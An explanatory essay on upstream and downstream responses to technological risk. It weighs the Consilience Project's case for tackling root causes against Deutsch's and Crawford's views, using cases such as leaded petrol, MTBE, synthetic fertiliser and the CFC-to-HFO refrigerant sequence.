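# Upstream and downstream responses to catastrophic technology risk, and the harms that solutions cause

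## What upstream and downstream mean

An upstream response to a danger acts on its causes. A downstream response acts on the danger once it exists, by blocking it, detecting it, containing it or repairing the damage. If a factory releases a poison, a law that makes the owner change the process is upstream, and a clinic for the neighbours is downstream. The words come from public health, and people who study industrial accidents, pollution and global catastrophes now use them too. Both kinds are safeguards, meaning measures intended to reduce the chance of a harm or the damage it does, but both can also cause harm themselves. A safeguard can be a device, a rule, an institution or a research programme.

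### The people in the river

McKinlay (1975), in *A Case For Refocusing Upstream*, introduced the image of upstream and downstream to public health with a story he credited to his friend Irving Zola. A physician beside a fast river hears a drowning man cry out. He jumps in, drags the man ashore and gets him breathing, then hears another cry, and another. The rescues take up all his time, so he never finds out who is upstream pushing people in.

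The people in the story are pushed in, and McKinlay blamed what he called the "manufacturers of illness": people, interest groups and companies that produce disease as a by-product of the goods they sell. His main example was the American food and drink industry, then worth $161 billion a year. He argued that it sold sugar and refined flour because they were profitable, and advertised them on a scale that health workers could not match (Coca-Cola alone spent $71 million on advertising in 1971). Health workers also reached people only after they had formed the habit.

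McKinlay divided the process into three stages: companies promote a risky behaviour, people take it up, and some of them fall ill and die. Medicine works at the last stage. Prevention, as health workers mostly practised it, worked at the middle stage by persuading individuals to smoke less or eat better, so McKinlay classed most prevention as downstream too. He also thought it unfair, because it blamed people for being unable to swim after somebody had pushed them into the water. One of his proposals was a tax tied to advertising, under which a company that spent $1 million promoting cigarettes would have to spend $3 million on health.

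McKinlay argues his case without estimating how much illness the tax would prevent. Some of his medical claims are careless. He wrote, falsely, that people in poor countries who eat no sugar never get heart disease or cancer. He conceded that rescuers do a good deal of short-term good, though he called their work ultimately futile. In a 1998 paper, he asked for a better balance between downstream efforts and policies aimed at whole populations, and added that such policies need their own evaluation methods. The parable cannot settle whether causes should come first.

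### The chain from incentive to recovery

Most technological dangers have more stages than a river with a bank. Take a new weapon:

- **Incentive.** A government fears a rival, or a company wants a contract. If each rival gains by arming and all of them end up less safe, they are in a multipolar trap.
- **Decision to build.** Somebody approves the project and pays for it.
- **Design.** Engineers choose, for instance, whether the weapon has a lock that only authorised people can open.
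- **Use.** Soldiers store it, carry it and train with it, and dealers may sell it on.
- **Accident or attack.** It goes off by mistake, or somebody fires it on purpose.
- **Damage.** People die and buildings burn.
- **Recovery.** Doctors treat the injured and the city rebuilds.

A safeguard can act at any of these points. A treaty can change the incentive, a refusal of funds can influence the decision, armed guards can prevent use, and shelters can limit damage. Intervening early is awkward for dual-use technologies, which can both protect and harm, because stopping the project also stops the protection.

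Other writers divide the chain into different stages. Kasperson and Pijawka (1985) started with human wants, followed by the choice of technology, an initiating event, a release of the dangerous material, exposure and consequences. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts defences by how far a catastrophe has progressed. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops it from reaching everyone.

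"Upstream" is therefore a relative term. Policing is upstream of an attack but downstream of the weapon. For Kasperson and Pijawka, preventing a leak from a chemical plant counts as upstream even though the plant already exists. McKinlay would have called a campaign against smoking downstream even though its audience is still healthy. In *Calmer waters downstream*, Trebeck goes further upstream than either, tracing floods, homelessness and loneliness to the way societies design their economies. There is no point at which everyone must stop tracing causes, so calling a measure "upstream" requires a reference point.

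For dangerous technology, the most useful dividing line between upstream and downstream is the moment the danger comes into existence. Measures that address incentives, the decision to build, or design are upstream, and later measures, including policing, are downstream. Design is a borderline case, since a lock built into the first model of a weapon is upstream but the same lock added to weapons already in circulation is downstream.

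The chain also helps explain why fixes go wrong. Robert Kates, a geographer who wrote a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), warned that a single fix usually misses another process in the chain or starts a new chain of hazards. Even the childproof medicine bottle, which he considered the most successful recent simple fix, is painful for old people with arthritis to open. He contrasted the bottle with commercial aviation, where airlines and manufacturers apply many fixes at every stage, from crew training to better aircraft.

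### Telling one harm from another

Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, distinguishes the target risk, which a safeguard is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the safeguard itself creates or increases. For airbags, the target risk is death in a crash, and the countervailing risk is death from the airbag. According to the regulator's figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags in American cars had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers by 1997. Passenger-side airbags had a much worse ratio, having saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

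Wiener took the idea from medicine, where doctors call an injury caused by treatment "iatrogenic". The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which he describes as the most thorough up to then, reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State and found such injuries in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. About one in seven of these injuries was fatal.

A countervailing risk is only the risk that a solution adds. Workers who strip asbestos from a building can get hurt, but they might have got hurt in another job too, so the countervailing risk is the difference between the two. Wiener wrote that his long list of examples showed how varied countervailing risks are, and that he was not vouching for each case. He also thought that three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly helped more than it had hurt, but admitted that the data for a proper test were missing.

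An externality is an effect on people who had no part in deciding the action. Externalities and countervailing risks overlap, but they are different. If a patient takes aspirin for a headache and gets a sore stomach, that is a countervailing risk but not an externality, because she chose to take the pill. Pollution from a smelter is an externality for the family living beside it, even though the smelter is not a safeguard. A co-benefit is a reduction in a risk other than the one a safeguard targets, as when a government lowers the speed limit to save fuel and fewer people die on the roads.

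People often confuse three situations that call for different remedies. Exhaust fumes are a side effect of a technology, and the usual remedy is a safeguard. A child's death from an airbag is a side effect of a safeguard, so the safeguard has to change. An airbag that never inflates is a safeguard that merely fails. It leaves the target risk unchanged, and the remedy is a better airbag. But if people take more risks because they trust a device that does not work, its failure also creates a countervailing risk.

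McKinlay noticed that downstream work can do harm. The competitive and impatient habits of "Type A" patients seemed to bring on heart disease. Doctors in his day were trying to calm these patients, while employers were advertising for people with the same habits. Patients who took their doctor's advice might lower their risk of heart disease but hurt their careers.

### Why people do not see it coming

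The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), gave five reasons why actions have results that nobody planned. The most obvious is ignorance, when people act before the relevant knowledge exists or without the time to get it. Another is error, typically from habit, when people assume that what worked before will work again in changed conditions.

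His third reason, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want the intended result so badly that they refuse to think about any other. Values can have a similar effect, because somebody who believes an action is a duty may regard its consequences as irrelevant. Merton took an example from Max Weber, in which Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty grew rich and then became less frugal because of their wealth.

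The last reason is that public predictions can be self-defeating, because people react to them. Marx predicted that workers would sink deeper into misery, and Merton thought this prediction helped spur the growth of unions, which slowed that process. Public warnings about a technology can work the same way, so when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it.

Merton also pointed out that unanticipated consequences are not always bad. For safeguards, it matters more that someone often did foresee the bad consequences but was not the person deciding.

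### Leaded petrol from knock to groundwater

The history of leaded petrol includes nearly every situation described above. Refiners added a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, to stop a fault in car engines. Governments later removed it, and refiners partly replaced it with another additive, methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which leaked into groundwater. Each step had its own upstream and downstream options.

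| Step | Upstream response | Downstream response |
|---|---|---|
| Engine knock | Design engines that tolerate ordinary fuel | Adjust the ignition and repair worn engines |
| Tetraethyl lead goes on sale | Choose another additive, or demand proof of safety first | Ventilate the plants and protect the workers |
| Mass lead exposure | Take the lead out of petrol | Test children's blood, treat the worst cases, clean the soil |
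| Petrol without lead knocks again | Build engines with lower compression | Restore the fuel's resistance to knock with a new additive |
| MTBE in groundwater | Test additives for their behaviour in water before approving them | Close wells, filter the water, pipe in supplies from elsewhere |

Knock happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early. It wastes power and damages the engine, and it kept early designers from building more efficient engines. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped knock. His group knew that alcohol also worked, but a tank needed far more alcohol than lead, and General Motors could patent the use of lead. Historians still argue over how much the patent influenced the choice of lead.

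Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died and dozens fell ill. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the greater danger was lead dust from exhausts, and that poisoning would build up so slowly that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of the US Surgeon General examined about 250 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, provided that rules protected the people who handled the additive, and asked for longer studies. Those rules were a downstream safeguard for workers. They failed to protect everyone else who breathed the exhaust, but they did not cause that harm, which was an externality of leaded petrol that Henderson had foreseen.

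The harm to children is well established, though its exact size is uncertain. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 4 IQ points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3). The data are observational, and although the analysis adjusted for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, such adjustments are never complete. Some of the lead also came from paint and pipes.

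McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, put the average loss at 2.6 IQ points per American alive in 2015. This estimate is even less certain, because national blood surveys began only in 1976 and they had to infer children's blood lead in earlier decades from leaded petrol sales.

The removal of lead from petrol began partly as a co-benefit of controlling other pollutants. In the 1970s American car makers fitted catalytic converters to cut carbon monoxide and smog. Lead ruins these converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel. It also limited lead to protect health. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent in those four years, in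 step with the fall in leaded petrol. Food makers were also giving up lead solder in cans around then, so petrol may not explain the whole drop. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol for cars had been on sale for 98 years, and engine makers and refiners had built their products around the additive. This was close to lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse.

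American refiners began adding MTBE to petrol in 1979 to prevent knock as they removed lead. Its use grew much more after 1990, when Congress required petrol in polluted cities to contain added oxygen, which MTBE supplies, so that it would burn more cleanly. MTBE was therefore meant to reduce two target risks, lead poisoning and dirty air. But it dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, and it leaked from underground tanks at many petrol stations. In 1996, MTBE contamination closed wells that supplied about half of the drinking water in Santa Monica, California.

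The Blue Ribbon Panel on Oxygenates in Gasoline, an expert group appointed by the EPA, reported in *Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water* (1999) that where refiners used these additives heavily, 5 to 10 percent of drinking-water supplies contained detectable MTBE. About 1 percent contained more than 20 micrograms per litre, around the level at which people can taste or smell it. Evidence that MTBE harms human health was thin then and remains so. On these figures, the countervailing risk was real and expensive, but far smaller than the harm from lead.

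Merton's "ignorance" fits this last step badly, because chemists knew that MTBE dissolves in water. A closer fit is one of the causes of countervailing risk that Wiener lists, the division of work between specialised agencies that each attend to their own hazard. Here, a clean-air rule led to water pollution. Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005 and told refiners to use more renewable fuel instead. They turned to ethanol, the alcohol that Midgley's group had tested in the 1920s.

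## The argument for addressing causes first

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation, opens *Development in Progress* with Thomas Midgley and leaded petrol. The paper treats the episode as typical of how people solve problems, rather than as an unlucky exception, and concludes that anyone facing a problem should try to remove its causes before inventing a remedy. Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker on catastrophic risk who co-founded the project, makes much the same case in interviews, including a long one with Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and the economy.

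### Five premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the gravest problems are results of earlier attempts to solve other problems.
2. People pursue narrow goals, and the costs fall on whatever the goal leaves out, such as people elsewhere, later generations and nature.
3. Competition punishes anyone who bears those costs voluntarily, because rivals who push them onto others grow faster.
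4. Side effects grow as technology becomes more powerful and spreads more quickly.
5. A remedy for a single risk also has a narrow goal, and people develop it under the same competition. Treating risks one by one therefore produces further risks, and the later ones are larger.

The writers give climate change, species extinction and nuclear war as examples of problems that came from solutions. Scientists built nuclear weapons to help win the Second World War, and the weapons remained after it ended. These are fair examples, but the premise is less informative than it looks, because almost everything people do is an attempt to solve some problem. Almost any man-made danger will therefore count as the result of a solution. The premise also leaves out natural dangers such as smallpox, which the writers agree nobody wants back.

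The evidence that narrow goals cause harm is better. Schmachtenberger gives the example of oil, whose price covers the cost of extracting it plus a thin margin, because competitors would undercut a seller who charged more. The price leaves out the damage from burning the oil and the fact that nobody can replace it. The Consilience Project makes a similar point about toxic chemicals. Regulators set a legal limit for each chemical separately, but people take in hundreds of them at once, and the Consilience Project knows of no test for the combined effect.

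In discussing competition with Hagens, Schmachtenberger described a company that wants to assess the risks of a new technology thoroughly. Meanwhile, a less careful rival reaches the market first and wins the customers. The rival never pays for most of the harm, because the law limits its liability. Each company can then justify cutting corners on the grounds that somebody less ethical would otherwise lead the field.

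Technology also spreads faster than it used to. Anyone with an internet connection can use new software on the day of its release, so a flaw can reach the whole world before anyone understands it. Side effects do not always grow along with the economy, although the writers claim that they do so exponentially. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1980, while the economy has more than doubled.

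If the premises hold, a safeguard can cause harm just as any other invention can, because people design it for one target risk, under pressure from rivals, and with technology powerful enough for its side effects to matter. The project therefore advises looking at upstream causes first, and often choosing "less of something already present rather than more of a new thing". It has turned this advice into a five-step procedure and added a design review it calls yellow teaming.

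### Generator functions and the multipolar trap

Schmachtenberger calls the shared causes of many risks their "generator functions". He hopes that changing one of them could reduce many dangers at once. According to *Metacrisis*, an overview of the debate about these ideas, he mainly has two in mind. One is perverse incentives, or rewards for doing harm, such as the profit from dumping waste in a river. The other is the multipolar trap, a term the blogger Scott Alexander popularised in 2014.

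Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are developing the same risky product. Each can test it properly or rush it to market. The profits below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns nothing by testing and 1 by rushing. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B, so both rush and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by testing. Neither company has to be wicked or stupid for this to happen. Economists call this two-player version the prisoner's dilemma.

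A government can end the trap by fining anyone who rushes. Any fine above 1 is enough, since rushing then earns less than 3 if the other company tests and less than 0 if it doesn't. Schmachtenberger accepts that states can do this at home, where loggers, for example, stay out of a national park because the police would arrest them. Hagens doubted that states manage it even at home, pointing to Brazil, which was clearing rainforest to grow soya, and Germany, which was importing trainloads of coal. Schmachtenberger replied that those governments were themselves competing with other countries for growth. Nobody can police that competition, because punishing a country that has nuclear weapons may do more harm than the original offence.

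The remaining option is agreement. He thinks the United States and China could together persuade the rest of the world, if their leaders saw where the race was leading. In the table, this would change the payoffs. If a company that rushed alone earned only 2, perhaps because an accident would ruin the market for everyone, each company would prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to test. Inspections might then be enough, where fines would otherwise be needed. So good evidence about a danger can itself be an upstream measure, because it changes what competitors expect to gain.

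People sometimes escape these traps without a state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals for generations under rules they had made themselves. But most of these communities were small, and their members could watch each other, which is much harder for rival governments with secret laboratories.

Schmachtenberger also has an answer for people who point to past successes. Governments phased out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and reduced smoking, although companies were making money from both. He says reformers had to overcome only one industry in each case, whereas every industry and army uses energy, so almost everyone with power has a reason to resist limits on fossil fuels. This explains a good deal about climate policy, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because most countries have agreed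 to do without nuclear weapons, which are central to state power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

### What synthetic fertiliser did

*Development in Progress* uses synthetic fertiliser as its main example. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it in the form that makes up most of the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned the method into an industrial process. Factories still use the Haber-Bosch process, usually with hydrogen from natural gas, and most of the ammonia becomes fertiliser.

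The Consilience Project credits the Haber-Bosch process with largely freeing humanity from famine. It says that almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the process, and cites an estimate that nearly half of the nitrogen in human tissue comes from it. Vaclav Smil, who wrote a history of the process, similarly estimated that about 40 percent of people depend on it. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) puts the share at 48 percent. These figures are estimates of how many people synthetic fertiliser feeds with current diets and farming methods. Without the process, people would probably have eaten less meat and wasted less food, so the figures do not show that this many people would never have been born.

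The writers set 33 side effects against this benefit, nearly all of them harms, and sort them into effects on health, nature and society. The best documented is nitrogen pollution. Crops take up only part of the fertiliser, and rain washes much of the rest into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria break them down and use up the oxygen in the water, and the fish leave or suffocate. *Spreading Dead Zones and Consequences for Marine Ecosystems* (Diaz and Rosenberg, 2008) reports more than 400 of these dead zones, covering about 245,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Sewage and burning fuel also contribute to them.

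Fertiliser also pollutes the air. Ammonia from the fields forms fine particles that damage the lungs, and soil bacteria turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The project attributes about 2 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions to the supply chain for synthetic nitrogen. Much of the pollution is avoidable. Erisman and colleagues calculated that farmers used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2005 and people ate only 17 million tonnes of it in crops, dairy products and meat.

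The list omits explosives, though they support the argument better than most of the items on it. Manufacturers turn ammonia into nitric acid, which they need to make most military explosives. Before the First World War, Germany imported its nitrate from Chile. The British navy cut off that supply, and Haber-Bosch plants then supplied ammonia for the German army's shells, so the process was dual-use almost from the beginning. Erisman and colleagues linked explosives made from synthetic ammonia to 100 to 150 million deaths in the wars of the 20th century. That figure is an upper limit at best, because armies would have fought many of those wars anyway, with other weapons or with natural nitrate.

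The rest of the list is uneven, and the writers concede that some of the causal links are looser than others. The remaining items include genetically modified crops, the overuse of antibiotics on farms, the growth of cities and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle, all of which also have other causes. Another is damage to teeth from eating too much grain, a problem as old as farming. The writers also claim, without giving a starting date, that resource use per person has risen more than a hundredfold. Krausmann, Gingrich and colleagues (2009), in *Growth in Global Materials Use, GDP and Population during the 20th Century*, found that materials use per person roughly doubled over that century. The writers ask whether solving famine would "simply kill us, albeit more slowly", but they overlook that average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900.

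### The harm of doing without

The writers acknowledge the benefits of fertiliser but never weigh them against the harms. They treat poverty similarly. They doubt that poverty has declined because, they say, about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. But the world's population is about eight times larger now, so on their figures a person's risk of being extremely poor has fallen by about seven-eighths.

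Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban shows the risk of removing a cause too quickly. In April 2021 the government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser with almost no preparation, partly out of concern for farmers' health. It abandoned most of the ban in November, but the 2022 rice harvest was about a third smaller than the previous year's. Shortages of fuel and foreign currency also contributed to the drop. The Consilience Project recommends regenerative farming, in which farmers rebuild the soil with compost, cover crops and crop rotation, and does not call for such an abrupt change. Hunger would be the obvious countervailing risk, but the project does not estimate how many people such farming could feed.

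The argument therefore depends on how large the new problem is relative to the old one, not only on the fact that solutions cause problems. If *k* is the ratio of new harm to old, a fix that removes 100 units of harm and causes 30 has a *k* of 0.3. If later fixes do equally well, the remaining harm falls from 100 to 30 to 9 and soon becomes negligible. With a *k* of 1.2, each fix increases the harm, from 100 to 120 to 144.

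Treating risks one by one is a losing strategy only if *k* is usually above 1 or occasionally enormous. It was far below 1 when American refiners replaced lead with MTBE. The project's list of disastrous products, which includes thalidomide, asbestos and DDT, cannot show what *k* usually is, because the writers picked those products for the harm they did. They insist that the cases "aren't outliers". To test that claim, someone would have to take a random sample of solutions, including the dull and successful ones, and measure what each caused. Their better argument is that *k* rises as technology becomes more powerful, but they support it with examples rather than measurements.

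### Whether the great dangers share a cause

Rivalry between states explains a large part of nuclear risk. The United States began work on the bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union then raced to catch up. But ending the rivalry would not end the danger. About 12,000 warheads exist, and one could detonate by accident or be launched after a false alarm. Even if governments dismantled them all, people would still know how to build them.

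Biological risk fits the pattern less well. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and some of its officials believed the Americans were cheating too, as in a multipolar trap. But natural pandemics have nothing to do with military rivalry, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was not racing against anybody when it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s.

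Schmachtenberger often uses AI as his example, and companies and governments are clearly racing to develop it. But a single developer with no rivals and plenty of time would still have to make the system do what its designers intended, and the owner could still misuse it.

Competition thus contributes to all three dangers, to different degrees, but is not the only cause of any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each danger has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that rivalry accounts for half of each. Ending rivalry would reduce the total from about 6 percent to about 3. Three safeguards that each halved a different danger would achieve the same reduction. The choice depends on which approach people can carry out and what they would have to give up. The upstream measure would also reduce dangers that nobody has thought of yet, an advantage this calculation leaves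 out.

### The debate over the metacrisis

Schmachtenberger and others call the condition behind all these dangers the "metacrisis". An earlier version of the idea appeared in 1970, when the Club of Rome, an international group that studied the limits of economic growth, wrote of a "problematique", a system of problems that people could not solve separately. *Metacrisis* traces the word in roughly its present sense to a 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw, who blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on how society organises innovation.

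Writers disagree about the root cause. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell look for it in culture, particularly in the beliefs that humans are separate from nature and that material progress can be relied on. Schmachtenberger agrees that culture matters, but he argues that a company that became wise and cautious would lose its market to a faster one, so reformers have to deal with competition directly. This dispute complicates the case for treating causes first, because the two sides would start in different places.

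The idea has had a mixed reception among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many find it vague and want a specific problem paired with a specific remedy, a mechanism that connects the two, and a way to tell whether the remedy works. A new voting system meets that standard, but a plan to change "culture" could mean changing values, symbols or habits of thought, which probably don't matter equally. Defenders reply that the field is young and that people who insist on measurable results end up working on whatever is easy to measure. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but a weaker one for any particular programme, because its funders need to know whether to continue it.

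Some critics doubt that the remedy exists, because a single measure that works against war, pandemics, AI and ecological collapse is less likely to exist than several measures that each work against one. Defenders answer that separate remedies interfere with each other. For instance, controls strict enough to stop every dangerous technology could put too much power in too few hands. This is a serious point, but the designers of each safeguard could also address it without a single remedy, by checking how their safeguard affects the other risks.

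Incentives are also very hard to reform, because the parliaments, companies and international bodies that would have to carry out the reform have incentives that are part of the problem. Some critics would rather support the institutions that already work and build new ones alongside them. Others worry that if dangerous AI is only a few years away, a cultural change that takes decades will come too late. Defenders say that nobody can be sure of the timing, that culture sometimes changes quickly, and that at least a few people should work on root causes. Many critics could accept this as a reason to address causes as well as symptoms, but it does not show that causes should come first.

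### Problems as the price of progress

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, begins from almost the same observation as Schmachtenberger but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are inevitable because human knowledge is always incomplete, so every solution contains mistakes that people discover only later. He also argues that problems are soluble, since people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit once they know how. On this view, a run of new problems is a normal sign of progress, and the new problems are usually better to have than the old ones.

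Deutsch adds that nobody can predict the consequences of knowledge that does not exist yet. A society that holds back an invention for fear of its side effects keeps the problem the invention would have solved, and has less wealth and science to deal with the next unexpected danger. For most of history societies changed very slowly, and that did not protect them from plague, famine or conquest.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls his own version "solutionism" to distinguish it from the complacent belief that everything will turn out well. One of his models is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat when natural nitrate ran out, and urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air. Haber did so eleven years later. Crawford also regards safety as a part of progress that people have to work for. A solutionist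 can therefore accept that dead zones are a harm and treat them as the next problem to solve. Some evidence suggests that such damage can heal. After the Soviet Union collapsed, farmers around the Black Sea could no longer afford much fertiliser, and within about a decade a large dead zone there had mostly disappeared.

The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* asks inventors to work out the indirect effects of a new technology before they release it, but it also says that people will probably never know the full effects of the technologies they already have. Foresight is sometimes possible, as Yandell Henderson showed when he warned about lead in 1925. But a rule that demanded complete foresight would stop nearly every new technology, including most safeguards.

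The project objects in turn that people who want faster innovation never explain how to stop their solutions from causing worse problems. Deutsch and Crawford have a good answer for ordinary harms, which is that people notice and correct them. Too many people may suffer in the meantime, as they did during the long history of leaded petrol, but others survive to fix the problem.

That answer fails if the mistake is irreversible. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and a permanent tyranny might prevent people from correcting anything. Suppose that every century carries a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about half a percent, however well people solve their other problems. Now suppose that the risk halves every century, from 10 percent to 5, then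 2.5 and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 81 percent. Long-term survival therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and how fast.

Deutsch considers the end of civilisation, but replies that slow progress is dangerous too, because only knowledge can protect people from asteroids, new diseases and aggressors. He is right about asteroids, since learning how to deflect one mostly reduces the danger. But new knowledge can either raise or lower the risk from man-made dangers, and there is no general reason to expect defence to stay ahead of attack. Schmachtenberger expects the risk to rise unless people deal with the competition behind it, while Deutsch expects people who keep learning to bring it down. We can't use history to tell which of them is right, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that ended human history.

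In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The project wants developers to prove safety in advance only for technologies that could do catastrophic harm, and it names AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Fertiliser is not in that group, despite the damage it has done, because people can still use less of it or use it better. Trial and error is a poor method for the technologies in the group, and the case for acting on causes early is much stronger for them.

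## Fixes that replace one harm with another

A safeguard does harm most directly when it replaces one danger with another. People give up a dangerous substance or practice but still need what it did, so they adopt a successor that is dangerous in a different way, as when MTBE replaced lead in petrol. Refrigerants are a better test of the argument that fixes cause further problems, because manufacturers have replaced them four times since the 1920s, and every replacement had a side effect.

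### Four types of tradeoff

*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) classifies countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

- **Offset.** Surgeons operate on the carotid artery in the neck to prevent strokes, but the operation itself causes some strokes.
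- **Transfer.** A levee that keeps a river out of one town can push the flood into the next.
- **Substitution.** Chlorine in drinking water kills microbes, but it may cause cancer in the people who drink the water.
- **Transformation.** Police who chase a suspect to prevent crime sometimes crash into people who had nothing to do with it. According to figures Wiener cites, California police carried out 8,074 chases in 1994, and about a quarter ended in a collision. Of the 39 people who died, 12 were innocent bystanders.

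One safeguard can have several of these effects at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, summarises Graham's chapter on American fuel-economy rules. The rules made new cars more expensive, so people kept their old, inefficient cars longer, and this offset part of the fuel saving. Car makers also sold smaller cars, which protected their occupants less in a crash. A tradeoff can still be worth making. The chapter on drinking water concluded that using less chlorine would reduce cancer, but that the extra waterborne disease would probably do more harm.

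Nobody knows how common these tradeoffs are. Whipple acknowledged this in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), and thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2008) examined many alleged tradeoffs and accepted only a few as real. Sometimes the new risk had never appeared, and often regulators could have chosen a safer alternative at the time. Graham and Wiener criticised the study, and two of the three researchers defended it in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*. The study covered only cases that somebody had already called tradeoffs, so it can't show how often safeguards cause them.

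### From poisonous gases to CFCs

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as refrigerants. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. Methyl chloride leaking from household refrigerators killed about ten people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929.

General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had put lead in petrol. His team chose CFC-12, one of the chlorofluorocarbons. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley showed that CFC-12 was neither poisonous nor flammable by filling his lungs with the gas and breathing out over a candle, which went out. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam as well.

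CFCs are safe to breathe because they react with hardly anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them instead. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

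The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction and can react again, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

This was a prediction, and CFC makers disputed it for years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production recovered in the 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

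The treaty also dealt with the multipolar trap. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries gained little by refusing to join. From 1991, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. The Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

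### HFCs and HFOs

Manufacturers first turned to HCFCs, which are similar to CFCs but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. The table compares one common gas from each generation. Ozone-depletion potential is the ozone loss that a kilogram of the gas causes, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential is the warming that a kilogram of the gas causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The figures for the CFC, the HCFC and the HFC come from the Montreal Protocol.

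| Refrigerant | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 0 | About 0 | Poisonous and can burn |
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Destroys ozone, strong warming |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Some ozone loss, warming |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Warming |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 1 | Breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid |

HFCs solved the ozone problem, but their use grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Under the amendment, countries will cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85 percent, rich countries by 2036 and the others by the mid-2040s. Without such limits, HFCs would have added 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 assessment.

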